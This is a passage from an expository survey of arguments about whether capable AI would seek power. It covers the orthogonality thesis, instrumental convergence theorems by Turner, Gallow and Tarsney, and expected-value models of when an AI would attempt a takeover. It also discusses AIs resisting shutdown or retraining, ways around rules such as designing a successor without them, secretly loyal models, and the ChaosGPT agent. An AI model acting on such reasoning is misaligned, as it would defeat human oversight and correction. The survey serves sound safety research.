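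Häggström also describes a case in which the paperclip maker would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. If the captive agrees, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The captive works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. Bostrom lists less dramatic reasons for an AI to change its goals, such as becoming an agent that others can trust to keep a bargain.

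In discussing the thoughts AlphaGo lacks, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider an idea from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If a Go player uses "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins at Go", it makes no mistake in its own terms when it decides that killing people is not bad in itself.

This reply works well for an agent with one clear final goal that supplies all its standards. Most people instead have many half-formed aims and can use some of them to criticise others, as when a lawyer who values both money and honesty decides to leave a crooked firm. Häggström treats this as a human confusion that a superintelligence would lack. But an AI that gets its goals from training on human writing might be confused in much the same way, and thinking about its goals could then change them. People who think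 hard about their values sometimes become kinder and sometimes become fanatics, so the change might not be an improvement.

Häggström leaves open the possibility that objective moral truths, if they exist, could lead a system that reflects on its goals to better ones. Bostrom argues that even then, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty people use to grasp such truths.

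Human values might also affect how a system pursues its goal, even if they don't determine the goal. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* argues that Hume's separation of facts from values protects a system's final goal from this influence much better than it protects the way the system pursues that goal. For example, an AI that learned to negotiate from human conversations may also have picked up the habit of keeping promises, and might then keep them whatever it was negotiating for.

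### Selection for goals that support intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. It also accepts that an AI could understand human morality perfectly and not care. What it disputes is that an AI which keeps improving itself would hold on to a crude goal left over from training. The argument, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, goes roughly like this:

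1. A system's goal depends on its concepts, and those change as it learns.
2. Keeping a crude goal intact through such changes has a cost. A paperclip maximiser that revised its whole understanding of physics would have to work out again what counted as a paperclip.
3. A system that values intelligence and keeping its options open does not pay this cost, because its goal and its growth point the same way.
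4. Under long competition, systems of that kind will therefore win.

The essay uses humans as evidence to suggest that goals broaden as intelligence grows. The human urge to explore the next valley has grown into an effort to map the oldest light in the universe.

An obvious reply is that a paperclip maximiser could also pursue knowledge and computing power, as means to paperclips, and do nearly as well. How much "nearly" matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system devoted to intelligence grows by 10% in each round and a paperclip maximiser by 9.9%. If they start out equal, then after $n$ rounds the first is larger by a factor of

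$$\left(\frac{1.100}{1.099}\right)^n.$$

After 50 rounds it is less than 5% larger, and it takes about 760 rounds to double. A small disadvantage would eventually decide a very long contest but would hardly affect a short one. If the paperclip maximiser gained control of the world in round 50, it could stop the contest.

The essay treats this as the strongest objection. It answers that a ruler of the world would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants, so the pressure to be intelligent would never go away. That may be true, but a ruler can invest in intelligence without changing its goals. Another reader doubted that selection favours intelligence, because ants are very successful and a world in which software can copy itself using very few resources might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs.

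The argument remains speculative, because nobody has watched self-improving systems compete freely for hundreds of generations. Even if it were right, it would offer little comfort, because a system that valued greater capability and more options for their own sake would have final goals much closer to domination than making paperclips is.

People exert a different selection pressure when they delete models that misbehave. A participant in a discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that this could make good values and high performance go together if AI develops slowly and cannot deceive its developers. Both arguments are about which goals are likely, so either could be right while other combinations of goals and ability remain possible.

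### Whether long tasks require goals

A capable system might also have no goals. Early language models could write a business plan without seeming to want anything, and some people took this as a sign that worries about AI agents were mistaken.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that these models' lack of apparent desires and their failure at long projects were more or less the same fact. He says that a system "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out the oranges someone had put in, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

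Long projects run into surprises, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a test failing for no obvious reason. A system that changed its target after each setback would not finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares thinks this is almost true by definition.

MIRI makes the stronger claim that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". *The problem* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which steers towards a win whatever its opponent does. MIRI adds that companies are trying to make their models more goal-oriented, because customers will pay for a system that gets things done.

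Some experimental evidence links adaptability to success. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested AI agents on simple tasks designed to measure qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability task, based on developmental psychology, correlated very strongly (0.95) with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. But scores on most AI benchmarks rise together, so the correlation does not show that adaptability made the agents good at repairs.

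Agents have become much better at long tasks since Soares wrote, so they must have become better at returning to a target after setbacks, but it's less clear that the target is their own. In the discussion of Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a system might be very good at working out which action would get the most X, and just as good at doing the same for Y. People could then change what it pursued by changing the instructions. Christiano thought that arguments about AI risk depend on a stronger kind of wanting, one that people cannot control or test so easily.

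To find out whether an AI has a lasting aim of its own, testers would look for an outcome that it steers towards under many different instructions, and keeps steering towards when told to stop. Persistence in a single task is not enough. A taxi driver who gets round three road closures to reach the station is persistent, but may only be doing the job, and in that case will turn round if the passenger asks for the airport instead. A driver who always finds a reason to go past a cousin's shop, wherever the passenger is going, has an aim that did not come from the passenger.

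An assigned goal can also be much narrower than it looks. Another participant in that discussion noted that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop a person from tipping over the board. Its goal covers only the moves in the game. An agent that runs a company's accounts has information about more of the world, including the people who might interrupt it.

This doesn't make assigned goals safe. A driver with no aims of their own may still run red lights if the passenger insists on speed. Soares also claims that training a system to achieve one thing can leave it wanting another. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet humans want good food, warmth and admiration, and they invented contraception. An AI trained to finish whatever task it is given might similarly end up with aims that go beyond any task. A system can be good at long tasks with or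 without such aims, so whether it develops them depends on the training.

A reviewer of Soares's post added that a system could have more than one goal. It might want to finish a project and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority when the two conflict. For this reason, many people finish long projects without cheating.

### Capable systems without goals of their own

If great ability doesn't require lasting aims, developers could try to build highly capable systems without them. Eric Drexler proposed one way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that AI could reach superhuman levels as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. One might design a chip, another might check the design, and neither would pursue any goal after delivering its result. Together, the services could do everything people want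 from a single superintelligent agent, including research on better AI.

Bengio and colleagues went further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities where the answers are uncertain. The system could help scientists with their research. It could also check actions proposed by other AI systems, estimating how likely each is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

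Both proposals rely on a real difference between knowing how to bring something about and trying to do it. Participants in the discussion of Soares's post disagreed about how far this difference goes. One argued that an "oracle", which only answers questions, could explain how to build a fusion power plant without wanting one. Another replied that a good enough answer would have to anticipate obstacles and revise the plan around them, so the oracle might do much the same thinking as an agent, only inside a simulation. But a detective can think through how to commit a murder without intending to commit one, and such thinking is dangerous mainly if something acts on the result.

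Anyone with access to an oracle could also easily write a short program that queries it for the best next step towards some goal, carries out that step, reports what happened and repeats the process. The combination behaves like an agent even if the oracle has no goals, just as a company can pursue a ten-year plan that none of its employees cares about. Drexler's services have a similar weakness, because a customer who has to coordinate fifty of them will soon want another service to do it.

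So these designs could make a system less likely to choose to take over, but much of the danger of misuse would remain. They would also protect people only if developers chose them over agents that need less supervision.

### Whether capable systems must maximise something

Some people think capable systems would form goals whether or not anyone built them in. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* mentions "coherence arguments", which may imply that a system with some goals will become more strongly goal-directed over time.

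The usual illustration is a trader with circular preferences, who would rather have an apple than a banana, a banana than a cherry, and a cherry than an apple. If the trader will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred fruit, someone can keep trading the fruits in a circle and collect a penny each time. A mathematical theorem shows, roughly, that only an agent that maximises *expected utility* has preferences free of this kind of inconsistency. Such an agent gives every outcome a value, weights it by its probability, and picks the action with the highest total. The argument is that a capable AI would avoid being cheated, so it would act like a maximiser of some kind.

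The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that this argument fails. One reason to doubt it is that a system needs to avoid only the losses it is likely to meet. The fruit trader could keep its circular preferences and refuse to trade after the third swap. Hardly anyone makes a living by exploiting people's circular preferences, although many people probably have some.

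Even if the argument succeeded, it would show very little about whether an AI would seek power. Armstrong and Mindermann's mathematics includes a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Any agent maximises such a function, even a rock, for which the function rewards doing nothing. To predict that an AI will gather resources or resist correction, one has to know that it cares about outcomes in the world, and how far into the future. An AI could be perfectly consistent and care only about following a set of rules today.

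### Errors on long tasks

If long tasks made systems more and more like single-minded pursuers of a goal, their mistakes should be consistent too. A system that was after the wrong thing would go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this by giving models the same question at least 30 times. They divided the errors into two parts:

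$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

The researchers tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Long attempts were also much more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a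 different response almost every time, which one would not expect from a model with a settled wish to stay switched on.

Larger models were not always more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

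Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is good evidence against the idea that capable models automatically become single-minded. However, variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic. Suppose squared bias falls from 4 to 1 while variance falls from 4 to 2. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50% to 67%, even though the model's answers vary less and its total error falls from 8 to 3.

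Scattered results can also come from a steady aim, as when a beginner at darts aims at the bullseye every time but misses in different directions. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the study switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models tested could also explain the results.

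Hägele and colleagues note that most questions in their study had a right answer that the models' training had rewarded, so there was little chance to see the models pursue a wrong goal. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake would come to cause most of the models' errors as the models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink.

Developers may also be able to reduce incoherence. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent often can't undo a step and try again, but it can check its plan before acting and notice when it has gone off course. Companies have good reason to add such checks because customers want agents that finish the job, but the same checks would also help an agent stick to a bad goal.

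## Whether an AI with other goals would seek domination as a means

An AI with no wish to rule anyone might try to take over the world because control would help it get something else. This is the most serious reason to think that a system able to dominate would try to, since it doesn't require evolution or a designer to have given the system a drive for power. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises Omohundro's argument as assuming only that a system acts rationally towards some goal. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Being switched off would stop a system from making progress towards almost any goal, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

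Besides survival, Bostrom lists several means that would help with many different goals, including keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later writers usually treat most of these as forms of power.

The amount of power that would help an AI depends on its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a robot meant to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. An AI whose goal covered the whole world for centuries would have reason to gather far more resources and influence.

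In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the alignment researcher Alexander Turner complains that the participants in the 2019 exchange never debated how likely it is that seeking power would be an AI's best course of action, or that an AI would learn to seek it. Several philosophers and computer scientists, including Turner, have since tried to work out these probabilities.

### From useful to pursued

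The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that power is of course useful if it means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, but that free birthday candles are useful too. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

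Whether an agent would pursue power also depends on what it would have to give up and what else it cares about. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help with many of a philosopher's ends, but a philosopher who values the time more than the money won't try to become one. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter to him too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival. Avoiding shutdown may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole, so we need to know all its goals and how much weight each has.

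The claim that an AI would try to disempower humanity concerns how much power it would seek, as well as whether it would seek any. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over the human race. An AI that kept asking for a bigger computing budget would be seeking power, but far less than domination requires.

An AI with other goals would seek domination only if it found disempowering humanity an acceptable means to those goals. A slight error in its values would not be enough to make it accept this. Thorstad describes two ways it could happen. The AI might care far too little about what happens to people, or it might care so much about something else that this outweighs even a reasonable concern for people.

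Thorstad doubts that language models will have such extreme values. In an example of Russell's, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave moral reasons, so it did not treat the assigned goal as the only thing that mattered. But its answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a model would act if it controlled a laboratory.

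### A theorem about staying switched on

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power. A small case shows how the main proof works. Suppose an AI can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or it can stay on and then choose between two others, A and B. Whichever outcome it reaches is permanent. We don't know what the AI values, so we deal out the values 1, 2 and 3 at random. There are six ways to do this:

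| Value of shutdown | Value of A | Value of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six, or two times in three. The AI doesn't value survival for its own sake in any of them. Staying on wins more often because it leads to more outcomes, one of which is likely to be the AI's favourite. With $n$ outcomes available after staying on, the chance that staying on is best is

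$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

so it is 90% with nine outcomes and 99% with ninety-nine.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an environment as a set of states with actions that lead from one to another, and a goal as a reward for each state. If a set of rewards makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards for shutdown and A makes staying on best. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown can never be the majority. If there is a further outcome such as B, some goals that favour staying on have no such partner, and goals that favour shutdown can be the minority.

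They also define power mathematically, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total reward an agent could collect starting from $s$. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over possible goals. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control which state it starts in, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit.

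If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such reward. A state that leads to a choice of two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, but a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to these situations therefore favour staying alive for now, though hardly any resemble the game's real scoring.

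The theorem is true, but its assumptions are restrictive. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, and its result about shutdown applies to agents that care about their average reward over the very long run. "Most goals" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, not most of the goals that developers are likely to give an AI. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

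The theorem is also about optimal behaviour, what an agent would do if it always found the best way to collect its reward. Training doesn't produce such agents. A trained system may never consider a strategy that would earn more reward, or may care about something other than the reward. In a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner treats optimal behaviour as a way to formalise "highly intelligent" and then extends the theory to learned behaviour.

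### What the count depends on

Counting outcomes is less objective than it looks. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an AI can enter but never leave, and where it does something harmless in each state, such as counting sheep. In the small case above, a Dreamland with three states would be the best choice three times in five. By the theorem's logic, most AIs would choose a big enough Dreamland, so developers could solve the problem by offering them one.

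Hardly anyone would believe that. A clever agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and would value them similarly. But then the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will choose, including when one of the options is shutdown.

This objection weakens the argument from counting states more than it weakens the original idea. An AI that wants something in the outside world, such as a finished bridge, has a reason to stay on however the states are counted, because it can affect the bridge if it stays on and cannot affect it from Dreamland. But this reason depends on what the goal is about, so the argument no longer applies to "most goals" without assuming anything about them.

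Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. Suppose someone gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the road and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would turn this person into a robber, but that doesn't show that the person could easily have been one. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most rearrangements would lead the person to commit a crime, but the old lady is in no more danger than before. To judge an AI, we similarly need to know which values its training is likely to produce. An AI that avoids shutdown also isn't necessarily trying to disempower anyone. It might try to if it thought it could never be safe while people were able to switch it off, but the theorem does not show that it would.

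### Dangerous plans and dangerous planners

Some people think the danger doesn't depend on the AI's values. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, 2023), Rob Bensinger argues that the danger is "in the task itself". He says that if we picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological feat, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He reasons that success takes knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things, and that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering as many resources as possible and removing threats. In his view, humans are both a resource and a threat.

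Bensinger claims that most successful plans for a single hard goal are dangerous. Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, replies that this differs from instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals favour similar actions. Turner argues that predicting what an AI will do from either claim requires an assumption about how it chooses plans. Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects this choice, including the AI's goals, habits and way of searching for ideas.

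Suppose the plan most likely to succeed is dangerous and has a 90% chance, while the best safe plan has an 80% chance. The 10-point gap is a fact about the world, but the AI's values determine whether it accepts the lower chance. An AI that cares only about success will choose the dangerous plan, and one that refuses to harm people will choose the safe one. The danger would come from the task itself only if there were no safe plan.

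A reader answered with an analogy from physics. If two containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, someone who closes it won't trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, mainly because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. This explanation holds even though a device could, in principle, track every particle and move the door fast enough to sort them. Similarly, the fact that most successful plans are deadly might explain why a particular AI turned out to be deadly, even though a safer one was possible. The reader thought it an open question whether AI is like the gas. Turner replied that even if most such plans are deadly, it is wrong to blame the plans rather than the way people generate them.

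Turner has the stronger argument about what a prediction requires. Nobody picks plans at random, and a language model learns how to do things largely from human writing, in which most plans for building something don't involve killing everyone. But Turner accepts that it is reasonable to conjecture that training an AI very hard for success would make it choose dangerous plans. If that conjecture is right, how companies train their systems matters more than how many dangerous plans exist.

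### An agent with random desires

Gallow examines the same thesis with decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. Gallow's example is Sia, a superintelligent agent who always chooses what best satisfies her desires. Her desires are unknown, so Gallow draws them at random from all possible desires.

If Sia has a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, so it tends to be middling. A sure thing can be extremely good or bad, so it is more often the best option and also more often the worst. But with three acts, the chance that she picks any given one is never below 25%.

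The main reason to seek power is that it helps later, and one-off choices leave this out, so Gallow also considers sequences of choices. Suppose Sia can take the one prize available today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from 25 others tomorrow. If her desires give each prize the same chance of being her favourite, today's is the best with a probability of 1 in 26, so she waits about 96% of the time. Sia is biased towards choices that leave her more choices later, much as in Turner and colleagues' theorem.

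She also tends to protect her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and then pick one of two prizes, or change them in a way that would make her pick the first. She may also care whether her desires change, so there are three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and picks the first prize, keeps them and picks the second, or changes them and picks the first. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

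Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival, technology or resources. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Playing allows more choices later, so she will probably play, despite a one-in-six risk of death. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the idea that building a superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

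Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the link with survival. He argues that a living agent has more options than a dead one, because it can do nothing, as a dead agent does, or it can act. Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that being alive and idle leads to the same results as being dead, whereas Gallow allows that Sia might care about the difference and might even prefer to be dead. Gallow's approach is more faithful to the idea that an AI could want anything, but Tarsney's fits most goals that people would actually give an AI, which concern the results of its work.

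### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including the probabilities it can give them. If one position allows everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

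Real choices are rarely so clear, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an AI can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any single outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the best chance of a satisfactory outcome for two kinds of agent.

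| Agent | Can rule one outcome out | Can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three of the four outcomes will do | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please: only one outcome will do | 33% | 50% |

Neither position gives more power in a sense that would predict what both agents do. Tarsney proves more generally that, without information about an agent's goals, no ranking of all positions by power can reliably predict which position the agent is more likely to choose.

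This problem doesn't arise with absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so no other position could be better for achieving its goals. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about AIs that have a good chance of gaining such power. Even they might not try for it if they already had very good prospects of achieving their goals or if the drawbacks of trying were very serious. If future AIs instead live in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest can't hope to control everything, the theory predicts little about what they will do.

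Thorstad's objection to Turner and colleagues applies here too, because an agent that put itself in the best position to achieve its goals might be trying to help people. Tarsney accepts this and doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be random. An agent can also gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

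### Whether an agent would protect its goals

Gallow regards goal preservation as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It is also among the most worrying for developers, who need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require goal preservation.

Southan and colleagues say that an AI that abandons its goal never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it still has. Someone who wants to run a marathon and never trains does fail in this way, but someone who trains until they stop wanting to run it does not, because they no longer have an end that requires training. Southan and colleagues distinguish choosing suitable means to an end from choosing one's ends for good reasons, and point out that the instrumental convergence thesis is only about means.

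The main reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, quoted in an online discussion of the paper, is that AIs may judge the whole future by their current values, roughly as people do. A parent would refuse a pill that removed all love for their children, even though they wouldn't mind afterwards, because they care now about what will happen to the children. Häggström's paperclip maker would usually refuse a new goal for the same reason. So the paper's argument may be right about what rationality strictly requires and still do little to reassure a developer. It is more reassuring about systems that care only about the present step, since they don't care what they will want later.

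### When an attempt would pay

These results leave open what greater ability would change. A simple calculation helps, for an AI that weighs its options by their expected value. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI and a failed one 0, and let continuing to comply with people be worth $C$, somewhere between the two. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p,$$

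so the attempt pays only if $p$ is greater than $C$. An AI that gets 0.9 by complying needs a better than 90% chance of success, and one that gets 0.3 needs a better than 30% chance.

Now suppose that the AI also dislikes taking over, because it cares somewhat about the people it would harm or about keeping its word. If this lowers the value of success by $k$, an attempt pays only if

$$p > \frac{C}{1-k}.$$

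| Value of complying | Chance of success needed if takeover has no cost | Chance needed if it costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | More than 90% | No chance is enough |
| 0.6 | More than 60% | More than 75% |
| 0.3 | More than 30% | More than 37.5% |

In the top row, success is worth only 0.8 to an AI that dislikes taking over, so it would refuse however capable it became, even if it were certain to win. But an AI that gets 0.3 by complying would switch from obeying to attempting a takeover if greater ability raised its chance of success from 20% to 50%, even though its goals had not changed. Testers who had watched it behave well for years would have seen only what it did when its chances were poor. Greater ability therefore changes behaviour only for some goals, but the change can be abrupt.

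The value of complying, $C$, depends partly on the goal. An AI that wants cures for diseases can get most of what it wants by working with people in a laboratory, so $C$ is high. An AI that wants to turn all available matter into paperclips gets almost nothing from complying, so it might attempt domination even with a 1% chance of success.

Whether an AI would seek domination also depends on how people treat it. If a system expects its developers to delete it next week, complying may be worth hardly more to it than a failed takeover, so it has little to lose by trying. Greater ability can also raise $C$, the value of complying, because a more capable system can achieve more through honest work. If an upgrade raised the chance of a successful takeover from 30% to 60% but also raised $C$ from 0.5 to 0.7, the AI would still comply.

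Gallow objects to the argument, which people sometimes make, that a superintelligence would seek power because power would cost it so little. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so Gallow says the argument assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. Greater ability could reduce the time and money a takeover would need, but it would not by itself make an AI less averse to harming people.

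### Limited ambitions

An AI's goal might also be too modest to make a takeover worthwhile. In Gallow's example, an AI called Sia has the single goal of bringing someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the delivery.

How far ahead an AI cares about matters as much as the quantity it wants. Suppose an AI gets one unit of what it wants each day by complying, while a takeover would bring it nothing for the first 1,000 days and then ten units a day. If the AI cares about the next $H$ days, complying is worth $H$ units, and a takeover that is certain to succeed is worth $10(H-1{,}000)$. The takeover is better only if $H$ is more than about 1,111 days. An AI that cares only about this month's work would not attempt a takeover unless greater ability made it much faster.

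A modest goal can still extend far into the future. An AI whose only goal is to keep one painting safe forever has to consider fires, wars and governments that might one day sell the painting. Settling for "good enough" doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Turner notes that the mathematical results can also cover agents that accept any sufficiently good state of the world. Whether such an agent takes over depends on whether it can easily meet its standard without doing so, and on which of the acceptable plans it picks.

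### Caution

A cautious AI would need better odds before it tried to take over. Suppose complying gives it 1 unit of resources, a successful takeover gives it 100, and a failed one gives it nothing. If it values every unit equally, it needs more than a 1% chance of success. If it values resources by their square root, 100 units are ten times as good as one, and it needs more than 10%. If it values $r$ units at $r/(r+1)$, which never exceeds 1, one unit is already worth half of the maximum, and it needs more than 50.5%.

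Caution deters an AI from taking over only while a takeover is riskier than complying, and complying has its own risks. Suppose an AI's goal will fail completely if anyone retrains it, and the AI sees a 5% chance of this if people remain in charge. Complying then gives its goal a 95% chance of success. If the AI becomes able to take over with a 99% chance of success, and has no objection to doing so, caution favors the takeover.

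### Rules against certain acts

An AI might instead refuse some acts whatever they would achieve. If an AI weighs taking over against complying, its dislike of taking over counts against the attempt, but a good enough chance of success can outweigh that dislike when complying is worth little enough to it. A rule against an act removes it from the options. An AI that will not deceive its developers doesn't consider how much it would gain by deceiving them, just as most people who pass an unattended pram don't consider what they would gain by stealing it.

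Tarsney accepts that no goal guarantees that an agent will seek power if the agent may have an arbitrarily strong aversion to some kinds of action. But someone who knew nothing about an AI's basic preferences would have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so Tarsney suspects that such agents would still be more likely than not to choose power. Developers know more than this, because they can train an AI to refuse particular acts. If the training works, most of the calculations about random goals no longer apply to that AI.

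But a rule covers only the acts it describes. An AI with a rule against seizing control could persuade people to give it control, make itself so useful that nobody dared to switch it off, or design a successor without the rule. An AI that cared about the reason for the rule would avoid these routes too, but one that treated the rule as an obstacle to its goal would have reason to look for them, and greater ability would help it find them.

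## How AI systems are given goals or acquire them

People state some of an AI system's goals in instructions and try to instil others through training. Training can also leave a system with goals that nobody chose. Because goals that arise in these ways are not random, proofs about agents with random goals apply only loosely to real AI systems.

### Goals given in a sentence

In April 2023 someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT, using a free program that lets a language model work through a list of goals on its own. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), its goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapon ever detonated and decided to tweet about it to attract like-minded followers. It also asked a second AI agent to help with the research, but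 that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, and ChaosGPT failed to persuade it. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT had affected the world only by posting two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

ChaosGPT had the goal of domination without the ability. Its user supplied the goal in a few seconds, so someone has already been foolish enough to build a machine that pursues power. But the goal was only text, and replacing it with another sentence would have given the agent a different task, such as planning holidays.

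A capable AI system that does not seek power itself could still help a person who does. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people. A coup can fail if enough soldiers refuse to follow orders or enough officials refuse to work. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle.

The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him or her. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that governments and armies later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan the coup and develop weapons. In the last case, the systems would only need to follow instructions. A secretly loyal model has something like a goal of domination, but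 it would put whoever planted that goal in charge, not itself.

### What developers train models to value

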